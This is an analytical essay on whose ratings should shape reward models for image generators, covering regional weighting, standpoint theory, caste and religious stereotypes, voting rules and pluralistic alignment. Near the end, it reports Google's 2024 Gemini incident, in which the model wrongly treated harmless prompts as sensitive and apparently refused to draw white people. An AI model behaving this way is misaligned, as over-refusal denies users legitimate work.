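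The outcome also depends on how the developer groups raters into regions. If all the outsiders count as one region, Kampala's region has half the weight and the street image gets the higher reward. If they count as two, such as Europe and Southeast Asia, Kampala's region has a third of the weight and the street image's share falls to 47%. The hut image then gets the higher reward, even though the raters and their views are the same.

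Under the **worst-off region** rule, an image's score is the lowest that any region gives it. Bradley-Terry rewards from different regions have no common zero, so the developer first has to put them on the same scale. The developer can simply use each image's share of the votes in each region. The street gets 80% in-region and 30% elsewhere, so its score is 30%. The hut gets 20% and 70%, so its score is 20%, and the street wins. The reward difference in the table instead comes from setting the average of the two images' rewards to zero in each region.

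Here the number of raters in each region no longer affects the weights, but the strength of their preferences still affects the result. The street wins because in-region raters prefer it by 80 to 20, while outsiders prefer the hut by only 70 to 30. If the in-region figure were 60%, the hut would win. With just ten in-region raters, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer would choose the street even if the true figure were 80%, so chance in recruiting could reverse the result.

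The developer could also apply the rule to the whole set of images instead of to each image. If half the images show a street and half show a hut, the average score is 50% in both groups. Changing the mix in either direction would lower one group's average, so the rule would favour an even split.

The developer can train a separate reward model for each region and never combine them. In-region raters' votes lead to streets in 94% of images, and outsiders' votes lead to streets in 16%. Someone still has to decide which reward applies. If the choice depends on the region pictured, users everywhere get streets in 94% of images of Kampala. If it depends on the user's location, a user in Uganda gets 94% and a user in Norway gets 16%. When a prompt names no place, the choice can depend only on the user's location.

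Each region would need enough comparisons to train its own reward model, and a single reward for a country would still hide disagreement within it. In *CulturalFrames*, Chilean raters aged 18 to 24 gave images an average score of 0.77 out of 1 for matching the prompt, while those aged 45 or over gave an average of 0.45.

The developer can also choose a jury, fixing the make-up of the panel in advance regardless of the mix of available raters. With five in-region raters and four others, the street averages 58% of the votes. The developer can vary the panel by prompt, giving Ugandans most of the seats for Kampala and Finns most of the seats for Helsinki, or reserve seats for particular groups within a country, such as older people or a religious minority.

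The reward also depends on how the developer records each jury's votes. If the reward model learns from all nine votes, the reward difference is +0.31. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the minority's votes are discarded before training. The street wins in about 71% of juries, so the difference rises to +0.92, and the tuned model draws a street in 86% of its images.

No developer could convene such a jury for millions of images. A model could instead learn to predict how each kind of juror would vote, but it would need enough real votes from every group on the jury. Asking a language model to imitate the jurors is cheaper, but the small model that the DIVE team tried did this poorly for particular groups.

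## The case for letting the depicted group decide

In the Kampala example, the tuned model drew a street in anything from 22% to 94% of its images, depending on who voted. That arithmetic does not settle who ought to vote. The argument for leaving the decision to the depicted group has three premises:

1. A demeaning image harms mainly the group it shows.
2. Members of that group can tell better than outsiders whether an image is false or demeaning.
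3. The people who bear a harm and know most about it should decide how heavily to penalise it.

If all three are true, the depicted group's ratings should set the reward.

Researchers who work with communities have defended parts of this argument. Qadri and colleagues say that generated images can harm a group by affecting both its sense of identity and how outsiders see it. They draw on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who argued that dominant media control how other people see marginalised groups. They also conclude from their participants' comments that people from a culture notice things outsiders miss, and Kiden and colleagues conclude the same from their own participants' comments.

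The premise about who should decide has less direct support. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops wanted communities to keep sovereignty over their cultural data, and participants in the South Asian focus groups wanted control over how image models represent them. Applying these demands to a reward signal takes an extra step, because a group can have a say in the reward without having the only say.

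### Harm through other people's beliefs

People may feel insulted or diminished when they see a demeaning image of their group. One Pakistani participant in the focus groups feared that people would "stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". But an image can also do harm when nobody from the group sees it. A Norwegian investor who sees only thatched huts in pictures of Kampala might decide not to open an office there, without any Ugandan knowing why.

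In that case Ugandans still bear most of the harm, but the harm depends on what the investor believes, and Ugandan raters have no special knowledge of that. They might expect Norwegians to take the hut literally when most would recognise a cliché, or the reverse.

Studies of generated images provide little direct evidence that these images change beliefs. Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, says that image generators have immense power to shape viewers' opinions, but the study compares images and does not measure opinions. Participants in the focus groups described the effects of older media. One Indian woman said that when she travels abroad, people often ask her whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. Their question suggests that the film influenced them, but they may have already believed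 this and used the film as an example.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could show 100 randomly chosen Norwegians 20 generated pictures of homes in Kampala, 18 of them with thatched roofs, and show another 100 a set with only two thatched roofs. Everyone would then estimate the share of Kampala's homes that have thatched roofs. If estimates typically vary by about 25 percentage points around the average, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between the groups. The researchers could ask again a month later to see whether the effect lasts. Because a wrong estimate does harm only if someone acts on it, they could also ask whether participants would visit Kampala or invest there.

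The premise about harm also leaves out groups that are missing from an image. Bangladeshi participants told Qadri and colleagues that other people constantly take them for Indians. When a model fills pictures of "South Asia" with Indian clothes, it depicts Indians, but Bangladeshis and Pakistanis are the ones with a complaint. In the collection that Rastogi and colleagues assembled with students, the prompt "A religious Indian" produced only Hindu imagery. A Hindu rater might find nothing wrong with any one of those pictures, because the fault is that the set leaves out Muslims, Christians and Sikhs.

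Only a weaker version of the premise is therefore true. A demeaning image mainly harms the group it is meant to show, but a set of images can also harm the groups it leaves out. Some of this harm happens where nobody from any of these groups can see it.

### What standpoint epistemology claims

Standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position can give them better knowledge of some facts, offers philosophical support for the premise about knowledge. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls its central idea the "inversion thesis". People who suffer under a social hierarchy often have less education and authority than those above them, but may know some things better because of what they experience. For example, a woman may know more about sexism in her office than her male manager does, because she has had to deal with it and he can ignore it.

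Wylie rejects two stronger claims that people often attribute to the theory: that all members of a group share a fixed nature that gives them the same knowledge, and that a marginalised person automatically knows more or knows better. Wylie distinguishes a social location, which a person occupies, from a standpoint, which a person achieves by thinking critically about how that location affects what they know. Whether either helps with a particular question needs investigating, and gender or any other single attribute may turn out not to matter.

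The theory therefore gives less support to national panels than it may seem to. The inversion thesis is about people oppressed by a hierarchy, but a nation includes both those people and the people who benefit from oppressing them. A Swiss rater may notice that the lederhosen in a picture of Switzerland are German, but this takes ordinary local knowledge, not experience of oppression. An upper-caste Indian judging a picture of a Dalit shares that person's nationality but is on the other side of the caste hierarchy.

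Wylie also points out that nobody can maximise every quality of good knowledge at once. These qualities include fitting a rich body of local evidence closely and holding across many settings. A panel in Kampala offers the first, but a developer who trains one reward model for the whole world also needs the second, and cannot assume that the panel's judgements about roofs in Kampala apply to roofs in Nairobi.

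### Who gets to speak for the group

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò accepts the basic ideas of standpoint epistemology but criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be present. A journalist once offered Táíwò a story because he is Black and she is not. Neither of them had grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind, and if he had, they would probably never have been on the phone. The advantages that led her to ask him also made him unlike the people she wanted him to represent.

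Táíwò uses "elite capture" to mean that a group's most advantaged members gain control of its political agenda and resources. He contrasts about 112,000 Nigerian Americans who have advanced degrees with 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. Researchers who recruit through universities, professional contacts or English-language websites are much more likely to reach the first group. Two of the three Nigerians in the Gemini study, for example, lived abroad.

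Táíwò concedes that deferring to such people is often better than what came before, since they may well know more than anyone else in the room. His objection is a reason to recruit panelists differently, but not to use only outsiders.

Even a perfectly representative panel might not penalise every false image, because the outcome depends on whether the developer asks if an image is demeaning or if it is stereotypical. The Swiss evaluators in the Gemini study knew that the pictures idealised their country but found none of them demeaning. If a developer penalised only images that the panel called demeaning, the model could keep drawing Switzerland as chalets and meadows. A penalty for stereotypical images would have applied to every picture.

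### Caste and religion in India

India is a hard case because an image can look normal to most Indians and still demean some of the people it shows. Caste is a hereditary ranking that traditionally ties families to particular kinds of work. Brahmins, the priestly caste, are at the top, followed by Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras. Dalits, whom other Hindus long treated as "untouchable", are outside the four castes and below them.

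Ghosh tested which castes Stable Diffusion treats as typically Indian by generating 100 images for each of a series of prompts and comparing them using CLIP. Images of "an Indian person" closely resembled those of high-caste people, with similarities of 0.71 to 0.77, but were less similar to those of low-caste, Shudra, Dalit and Adivasi (Indigenous) people, at 0.37 to 0.63. For images of people at work, the similarities were 0.67 to 0.76 for high-caste people and 0.44 to 0.53 for the other groups. The model usually showed "an Indian person" at a desk, but showed people from oppressed castes laying bricks or gathering wood.

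These prompts named the caste, which few users would do. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, instead gave Gemini 16 Indian names. Some had surnames common among upper or lower castes, some had surnames found in both, and some had no surname. In December 2025, the team generated 1,536 images showing each person, and every possible pair, in six areas of life such as eating, studying and worship. Gemini drew a smiling woman on a clean street with flowers for one upper-caste name, and a street cleaner in worn clothes with a broom for one lower-caste name. One picture for the same lower-caste name had a banner reading "Bhangi Colony", which marks the area as the home of a particular lower-caste community.

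Gemini made only one image for each combination of prompt and name, or pair of names, so any difference between two images could be due to chance. The team also did its own interpretation of the images and illustrated its conclusions with selected examples, without giving rates. The study is good evidence that a name alone can lead to caste stereotypes, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

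*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) reports similar contrasts by religion. In the generated images, a Hindu surgeon wears a surgical cap while a Muslim surgeon wears a religious skull-cap. Muslim bowlers on the national cricket team are also shown in skull-caps, although Muslim players have long bowled for India without them. These are also selected examples that the researchers interpreted themselves.

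Muslims make up 14.2% of India's population, according to a figure Ghosh and colleagues cite. If a developer picked three Indian raters at random for each image, 63% of the panels would have no Muslim member and only about 5% would have a Muslim majority. Pooling thousands of votes would not solve this. Suppose 90% of Muslim raters prefer the surgeon in the surgical cap, but only 40% of other Indians do, because the skull-cap makes the surgeon easier to recognise as Muslim. The surgical cap then gets 0.142 × 90% + 0.858 × 40%, or about 47% of the votes. The skull-cap wins, so a reward based on Indian raters' votes would teach the model the stereotype.

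Those percentages are invented, and none of the three studies had raters from different castes or religions score the images. But the focus groups give some support to the idea that people notice fewer problems when their own group is the default. Only participants from oppressed castes criticized Dalit clichés in detail. Indians complained less forcefully than Pakistanis and Bangladeshis that pictures of South Asia looked Indian.

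People from the same country as a minority do not necessarily know its customs either. The four researchers who made the skull-cap comparison all grew up in India. They noticed that the models often dressed people from the country's northeast in red, but could only speculate that red might be common in traditional clothes there.

National panels could fail minorities in rich countries too. Ghosh and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's images of a person from each country with its images of the same nationality hiking, cooking or doing other everyday things. A high similarity meant the clothes stayed much the same whatever the activity. The average was 0.70 for India and only 0.36 for the United States, which suggests the model dresses Americans appropriately for the activity. But when the prompt specified an Indigenous American, the model kept drawing feathered headgear, even if asked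 for a cap. A panel that mirrored the US population would include very few people with direct experience of that stereotype.

The premise that the depicted group knows better holds for some people and some questions. Someone who has lived with a stereotype is more likely to recognise it, and someone who knows a place is more likely to notice mistakes about it. Sharing a nationality with the people depicted doesn't guarantee either advantage.

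### From knowing about a harm to setting the penalty

People who suffer a harm and understand it do not always have the right to decide what happens next. A patient can refuse an operation because it mostly affects the patient. A burglary victim can tell a court how the burglary affected them, but a judge sets the sentence, partly because the sentence affects other people. A reward signal is more like the sentence, since it changes what the model draws for everyone, including members of the group who disagree with the panel.

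A majority's ratings could also remove accurate pictures of a minority. Students who worked with Rastogi and colleagues submitted a picture of a Bengali couple eating meat during the Hindu festival of Durga Puja as a violation of religious norms. The paper doesn't discuss whether the scene is realistic, but many Bengali Hindus eat meat and fish at the festival, while many Hindus elsewhere in India avoid meat on those days. If Indian raters as a whole set the reward, the model might learn to draw the Bengali festival without meat.

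One group's objection to an image can demean another group. The same study lists as demeaning an image that showed the Bunt community of Karnataka in "tribal clothing". The Bunts have a fair complaint if they don't dress that way, but an Adivasi viewer might ask why anyone should find it degrading to look tribal.

Sometimes it is unclear which group should decide, because the prompt doesn't say which group the person belongs to. Women wear saris in both India and Bangladesh, and Bangladeshi participants in the focus groups said that the models' saris had Indian patterns and styling. Suppose 90% of raters in each country prefer their own country's style for the prompt "a woman in a sari". If the two countries have equal weight, the vote is tied. If the developer weights them by population, India counts about eight times as much, and the Indian style gets 81% of the votes.

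The rule also gives unpleasant work to the people the images insult, as the demand for counselling among the students in Punjab suggests. Táíwò's moral objection to deference in general is that it can let everyone else avoid responsibility. For example, a developer who trains a model on demeaning pictures and then asks Dalits to find them all has passed on much of the work of fixing the model.

### Giving the group less than full control

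A developer could address the problem of national majorities by recruiting panels within countries, such as a Dalit panel for pictures of Dalits. This would probably catch more of the clichés about Dalit life, but the developer would have to know the raters' castes. Ghosh cites a 2018 survey by the rights organisation Equality Labs in which Dalits in the United States reported constantly fearing that colleagues or friends would discover their caste. Singh and colleagues repeat a warning that collecting caste data could lead to more discrimination. They left the names they used out of their paper so that nobody could use them against people.

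The developer would also need to know which panel should judge which picture. If a prompt contains only a surname, software would have to guess the person's caste from it, and Singh and colleagues object to Gemini doing the same. Some pictures show people from two castes, and the insult may lie in the contrast between them. When the team asked for a picture of one of two people leading a prayer, Gemini in one case drew the person without a surname leading and the lower-caste person sitting to the side. A panel that saw only half of that picture might find nothing wrong.

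Smaller panels still have internal hierarchies. Qadri and colleagues warn that separating Indians from other South Asians, and Dalits from other Indians, can create the false impression that the members of each smaller group agree. A Dalit professor and a Dalit street cleaner may see a picture of a street cleaner very differently.

The group could have **the power to object to images but not to prescribe what they show**. Ordinary raters would set the basic reward, and the developer would subtract a penalty from any image that at least half of the group's panel called false or demeaning. In the Kampala example with 10% in-region raters, the hut's reward is 0.62 higher than the street's. If the panel objects to the hut and the penalty is 1, the street's reward becomes 0.38 higher than the hut's, and the tuned model draws a street in 68% of its images instead of 22%.

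Someone still has to choose the size of the penalty. If it were 0.5, the hut would remain 0.12 ahead despite the panel's objection. The premise about who should decide matters most here, because a right to object has little effect if the developer can make the penalty too small to change the result.

Unless the rule limited who could object, a majority could still object to a minority's customs. For the festival picture, only Bengalis could object to how the couple celebrates. Other Hindus could still say they find it offensive, but that would not be a reason for the model to stop drawing Bengalis accurately.

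Workshop participants also suggested a stronger power, which would let small communities that do not want to be in training data have image models refuse to draw them. This might protect a community that values its privacy, but other people want models to depict them. A participant from Myanmar said he had tried almost every AI platform and none could draw Rohingya people accurately. For him, a refusal would have continued the erasure he was complaining about. A community would therefore need a fair way to decide whether to request refusals, and a few workshop participants could not make that decision for everyone.

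A developer could also publish the panel's reasons, so that other people can check factual claims such as "Dalits do enter this temple" and distinguish them from reports of what an image implies, such as "this picture makes us look dirty". If the panel objected to the meat at Durga Puja because "Bengalis don't do this", Bengalis could correct it. Readers could also tell from the reasons whether a flattering image is accurate or the panel just liked it.

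Kiden and colleagues had evaluators write short statements about their age and cultural background, which helps readers judge what each person is likely to know. For caste, however, publishing such details could expose evaluators to the discrimination they fear. The developer could publish the panel's reasons without names and describe the panel only as a whole. A panel should also be able to object when its members can't fully explain what is wrong.

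Payment and control over the data would ease some of the burden. Qadri and colleagues paid each participant the local equivalent of $300 for two 90-minute sessions and a survey. The 12-week student project gave the universities an average of $120 to $150 for each participant and supervisor. Better pay would be fairer but would not make the pictures less distressing. Developers could reduce the group's exposure by having its members identify each kind of insult once, training other raters to recognise it, and asking members to check a sample of those raters' work.

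Control is harder to arrange than payment. Rastogi and colleagues published the prompts and the students' explanations, but people must apply to the research team for the images. This limits misuse but leaves the researchers to decide who gets access. Ghosh and colleagues decline to recommend collecting more data from Indigenous people because they consider such recommendations extractive. An agreement could let a community's own organisation approve new uses of its ratings. It would also have to cover what happens if the community withdraws, because deleting the ratings would not remove their influence from a reward model already trained on them.

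With these changes, the premise about who should decide no longer gives the people who bear a harm control of the whole reward, but holds that they should be able to make their objections count even when most raters disagree. The argument then supports a guaranteed, substantial penalty when a well-chosen panel objects to how a model shows the panel's own group. A wider set of raters would choose among the remaining images.

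Táíwò's main example of a better alternative to deference shows how such a division of labour can work. After Flint, Michigan, changed its water source in 2014, residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water, but the state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. Residents collected samples, but they needed scientists with laboratories to test them for lead. Together they showed that the agency's report was wrong. Ugandan raters could similarly identify a demeaning picture of Kampala, while researchers in Norway test whether it changes what Norwegians believe.

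## The claims of users, a worldwide sample and trained raters

A panel of Ugandans could penalise pictures that show Kampala as a village, but someone would still have to choose among the pictures the panel accepts. Many prompts, such as "a doctor", "a kitchen" and "a wedding", also don't specify a country, so they have no obvious depicted group. In both cases, a developer could rely on people in the user's region, a sample of the whole world, or trained raters who apply a written policy.

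### The user's region

A teacher in Riga who asks for "a doctor" probably wants a picture for a Latvian classroom. Most doctors in Latvia are women, so a woman in a white coat will look normal to the pupils, as a male doctor would to pupils in Japan. The user asked for the picture and has to use it, which is a good reason to base the details the prompt leaves open on the user's surroundings. People would probably notice the difference, as residents in Basu and colleagues' survey did when prompts named their own country.

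OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports that governments also consistently ask for AI that fits local life. It describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum.

The argument is much weaker for pictures of other places, because the people they show may be a tiny part of the audience. If 95% of requests for pictures of Kampala came from outside the region, only about 20% of all new pictures of Kampala would show a street under the separate regional rewards from the earlier example. Every user would still get what people in their own region prefer. A user in Oslo can also post a picture of Kampala online, where people in Kampala may see it and developers may collect it to train the next model.

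A developer could address this by using the user's region only when the prompt names no place or group. The teacher in Riga would get an image of a doctor that suits Latvia, and Ugandans' judgments would still decide how Kampala is shown. The rule would still produce some errors, such as giving Latvian defaults to a Japanese student in Riga, but the student could correct those by adding a few words to the prompt.

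### A worldwide sample

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that a system should ideally take account of everyone it affects. For a model offered worldwide, that includes people everywhere. If a developer can't ask them all, the paper suggests choosing a representative group, which it expects to be fairer, more widely accepted and less likely to miss something important. The anonymous app users whose choices trained PickScore don't represent any particular population.

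Giving everyone an equal say could mean counting each person equally, so that a sample of 1,000 people would include about 350 from India and China combined, six from Uganda and one from Switzerland. If each country counts equally instead, Iceland has the same weight as India, and one Icelander counts as much as more than 3,000 Indians. Weighting each country by the square root of its population would be a compromise, giving India about 60 times Iceland's weight, but choosing among the three methods requires a judgment about fairness.

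With any of these methods, most people who vote on a picture of Kampala will never have been there. The developer could let them abstain, as *Whose View of Safety?* did by offering an "unsure" option to raters who lacked the cultural knowledge to judge an image. But if 10% of raters are in-region and the remaining outsiders split as before, more than five in six outsiders would have to abstain for the street to win. Many might still vote, because someone who has seen only pictures of huts has little reason to feel unsure.

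Real samples are also far from representative. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked written answers to prompts on which people's values differ. All had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. Participants agreed about 80% of the time with rankings that an AI model had produced from OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their responses suggested and postponed or rejected others. It acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone where cultures disagree, and suggests that future work could define several defaults.

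A worldwide sample has a better claim to decide general questions than to judge individual pictures. Even without local knowledge of a city such as Kampala, people anywhere can consider how many of the doctors a model depicts should be women when the prompt names no country and the developer doesn't know where the user is.

### Trained raters with a written policy

Under a written policy, a picture should get the same verdict in Manila as in Dublin, and anyone who disagrees can point to the rule, whereas votes come without reasons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues for publishing rules so that people can understand AI and help shape it.

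A policy can also protect a minority from the majority's preferences. In the earlier example, Indian raters as a whole preferred the Muslim surgeon in a skull-cap, although most Muslim raters did not. A rule against adding religious clothing that the prompt doesn't mention would remove the skull-cap regardless of how many people liked it.

However, rules reflect their writer's idea of what is normal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, calls for proper context and respect when a model presents "less mainstream" cultural, religious or political traditions. One example concerns the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, which many people there consider mainstream. The sample answer also mentions that some of the jirga's rulings conflict with international human rights standards. Many readers would defend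 including that, but an Afghan author might have chosen differently.

What a policy omits can also reflect who wrote it. The rule against hateful content lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples of protected groups, followed by "etc." A rater in India would have to guess whether caste counts. Trained raters can apply a narrow rule consistently and still miss most of what other people report, as may have happened with the stereotypes in *Adversarial Nibbler*.

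Defenders of written policies can reply that untrained raters also have norms, which nobody can read or amend. A developer could also let people from the places pictured help write the policy. For instance, Ugandans could write the examples for pictures of Uganda, and trained raters elsewhere could apply them.

### OpenAI's rules on stereotypes and local norms

The 2025 Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Users and developers can't override "root" rules, which include the ban on content that demeans or dehumanises protected groups. "Guidelines" are the weakest rules, and context alone can override them. The ban would cover a cruel caricature of a Ugandan, but it gives no guidance on a picture of a chalet that insults nobody, and only a little on a picture of a hut that some viewers find insulting and others don't.

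OpenAI says that localisation may change a model's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. This rule is harder to apply to pictures than to text, because a picture of a hut makes no explicit claim about Kampala. But if Norwegians who ask for pictures of the city mostly get huts and Ugandans mostly get streets, the two groups are given different accounts of the same place. Drawing more male doctors for users in Japan than in Latvia is easier to defend, because men make up a larger share of doctors in Japan.

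OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version includes a principle about following relevant social norms. The new version also drops most of the detailed style rules, on the grounds that style should depend on the user's preferences, language and culture. Someone still has to decide which norms are relevant, such as whether Norwegian or Ugandan norms apply when a Norwegian asks for a picture of Kampala.

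The limits on localisation appear to remain, since they belong to a set of "red-line" principles that did not change, according to thezvi's commentary on the revision, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. These documents describe OpenAI's aims. CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that, according to the company, its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

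### Pluralistic alignment

A single reward still turns raters' disagreement into one score, whoever the raters are. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise. They call a system pluralistic if it can represent diverse human values and perspectives, and they define three forms of pluralism. They mainly discuss language models but say the definitions also apply to images.

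A model has Overton pluralism if it gives all the reasonable answers to a query. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

A language model can put several views into one reply, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this. An image generator would have to return several pictures, because it can't merge a street scene and a hut without inventing a third scene. For "a person in Kampala", it might show an office worker, a student, a market trader and someone beside a hut. Seeing all four would correct any impression the user had that everyone there lives the same way, but other people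 wouldn't see that variety if the user posted only the picture with the hut.

"Reasonable" also needs a careful definition. If popularity were enough, the hut in the Kampala example would qualify, because most outsiders prefer it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window can create a false balance between views that don't deserve equal treatment.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully reflects a chosen attribute, such as a culture or a set of values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting language models to particular cultures as a popular use of it. An image model that works this way would draw a village for "a farmer in rural Uganda" and an office for "an accountant in Kampala". Using a broad attribute risks hiding differences among the people it describes. The systems that added sombreros and cactus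 to prompts naming Mexico adapted poorly to a stated context. A prompt such as "a doctor" states almost no context, so the model still needs a default.

A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. In the Kampala example, it would draw the hut in 20% of images to match raters from the region, or in 70% to match everyone else. The developer therefore still has to choose a population. Matching opinion also does not ensure accuracy, because the share of raters who like a picture of a hut does not measure how many homes in Kampala have thatched roofs. If 30% of the population prefers a demeaning picture, 30% of the images will be demeaning unless the developer excludes such pictures first.

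Ordinary alignment training tends to move models away from distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany. Their measure is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and increases as they diverge. For one version of Llama 2, alignment training increased the distance from Japanese people's answers from 0.40 to 0.55, and from Americans' answers from 0.37 to 0.53. Every aligned model they tested was further from people's answers to these questions than its original version. The questions involved no images, but the result resembles the way reward tuning can turn a small majority of votes into a large majority of pictures.

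### Counting rankings of several pictures

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to be explicit about how they do this. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the possible responses to a prompt, a stated voting rule combines the rankings into one, and the reward model is trained on the result. In another, a model is trained to predict how people with particular characteristics would rate each response. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines its predicted ratings.

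With only two pictures, a simple majority is the obvious rule. With three, the choice of rule can decide the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three unnamed options, which could equally be three pictures of Kampala:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Street | Hut | Market |
| 4 | Street | Market | Hut |
| 9 | Hut | Market | Street |
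| 4 | Market | Street | Hut |
| 2 | Market | Hut | Street |

The Borda count gives a picture two points for each first place and one for each second place. The market wins with 25 points, ahead of the hut with 24 and the street with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the market because it has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes. The street then beats the hut 12 to 11.

A method called ranked pairs compares the pictures two at a time. The majorities form a circle, because the street beats the hut (12 to 11), the hut beats the market (13 to 10) and the market beats the street (15 to 8). The method drops the narrowest result, the street's win over the hut, so the hut comes first. Each of the three pictures can therefore win with the same 23 rankings, depending on the method used.

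The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule for combining voters' rankings can meet all four of these conditions only if one person's preferences always prevail. The rule accepts any set of rankings, produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options using only voters' preferences between those two.

Near-duplicates cause another problem, and image models often produce them, as Gemini did in the test by Kiden and colleagues. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the street to the hut. The developer then adds a second picture of a hut, which everyone finds slightly worse than the first. Under the Borda count, the street gets 110 points and the better hut gets 145, so the hut now wins even though nobody has changed their mind. Conitzer and colleagues say that some standard ways of training on human feedback implicitly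 use the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, reports further conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of voting rules.

Raters may have a reason to exaggerate even when they score a single picture. Suppose a Ugandan rater thinks a picture of a hut deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two outsiders to give it 6 each. An honest answer would make the average 5, but the Ugandan can lower it to 4 by answering 0. If the developer uses the median (the middle score) instead, the result is 6 either way. It would also be 6 if the Ugandan sincerely believed the picture deserved 0, so a rule that prevents exaggeration from changing the result can also prevent a small group's honest objection from changing it.

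The developer could give Ugandans' votes extra weight. This would violate anonymity, the usual democratic requirement that swapping two people's ballots doesn't change the result. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that requirement should apply to AI, and mention that developers might give more weight to experienced raters.

They also discuss letting principles vote instead of people. For the hut, principles of accuracy and dignity might both favour the street, while a principle of recognisability might favour the hut. The result would depend on which principles were included, so whoever chose them would have much the same power as the author of a policy.

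### A region's prejudices about its neighbours

The same paper also considers building separate AI systems, such as one for each country, trained on its own citizens' feedback. Conitzer and colleagues warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and lead to conflict between the systems. A more immediate problem for images is that each country's system would also depict people from neighboring countries, whose feedback it was not trained on.

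If the prompt is "a burglar" and 65% of raters in one country prefer a picture of someone who looks like an immigrant from the neighbouring country, tuning as strongly as in the Kampala example would raise the share of burglars who look like immigrants from half to about 78%. Using the user's region only for prompts that name no place or group wouldn't prevent this, because "a burglar" is such a prompt. A panel that judges only pictures meant to show its own nationality wouldn't help either, because it would never see the burglars.

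A developer could still adapt images to each region while setting worldwide limits that no region can override. OpenAI's rules for text work roughly this way, because localisation can't override anything above the level of a guideline. But a ban on hateful content might not catch the burglar images, since a single picture of a foreign-looking burglar need not be hateful. The prejudice is in how many of the burglars look foreign, so the developer would have to test many pictures from the same prompt and show the results to people from the neighbouring country.

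### Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had complained about historically inaccurate images, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about an apparent refusal to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024).

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the mistake in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and wrongly treated some harmless prompts as sensitive.

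The correction addressed a real problem, but Google applied it too broadly. A request for a German soldier in 1943 is much more specific than one for "someone walking a dog," who could be almost anyone. Kiden and colleagues cite the case as an example of how efforts to reduce bias can cause other harms when developers ignore context.

Changing the raters' nationalities would probably not have prevented this, because most people in Uganda, Switzerland or Japan would notice something wrong with the soldiers if they saw the picture and the prompt together. But an average score could have hidden the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of test prompts are like the dog walker and 5% are historical. If the correction raises satisfaction from 60% to 80% on the first kind and lowers it from 90% to 10% on the second, the overall figure still rises from 61.5% to 76.5%. Raghavan doesn't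 say how Google tested the feature or who rated the images.

Raghavan says the feature should have shown a range of people by default and followed the prompt when it specified a type of person or a historical setting. Steerable pluralism matches this best. Letting the depicted group decide works less well here. The picture shows German soldiers, but Black people and the descendants of the Nazis' victims have at least as much reason as Germans to object to it.

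Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of the responses had offended users and shown bias. In a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), he promised updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing. Testing is the most relevant of these, because it can show where a sensible-looking rule about diversity fails on prompts that its writers didn't consider.

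### The candidates applied to three pictures

The table applies each approach to an alpine picture for "a person in Switzerland", a thatched hut for "a person in Kampala" and a man for "a doctor". The first two entries for the depicted group are based on what the Swiss and Ugandan evaluators said about Gemini's images. The other entries are predictions, which assume that people prefer pictures of doctors that match the workforce in their own country. The predictions for Kampala use the invented votes from the earlier example.

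| Who or what decides | Alpine picture | Thatched hut | Male doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depicted group | Stays if raters penalise only demeaning images; loses if they penalise stereotypes | Loses | Unclear, because male doctors, female doctors and women in general all have a claim |
| User's region | Common for users abroad, perhaps less so for Swiss users | Rare for users in Uganda, common for users in Norway | Common in Japan, less common in Latvia |
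| Worldwide sample, equal weight per person | Probably stays, as about one voter in 900 is Swiss | Probably wins, as fewer than one voter in 100 is Ugandan | Japan counts more than 60 times as much as Latvia |
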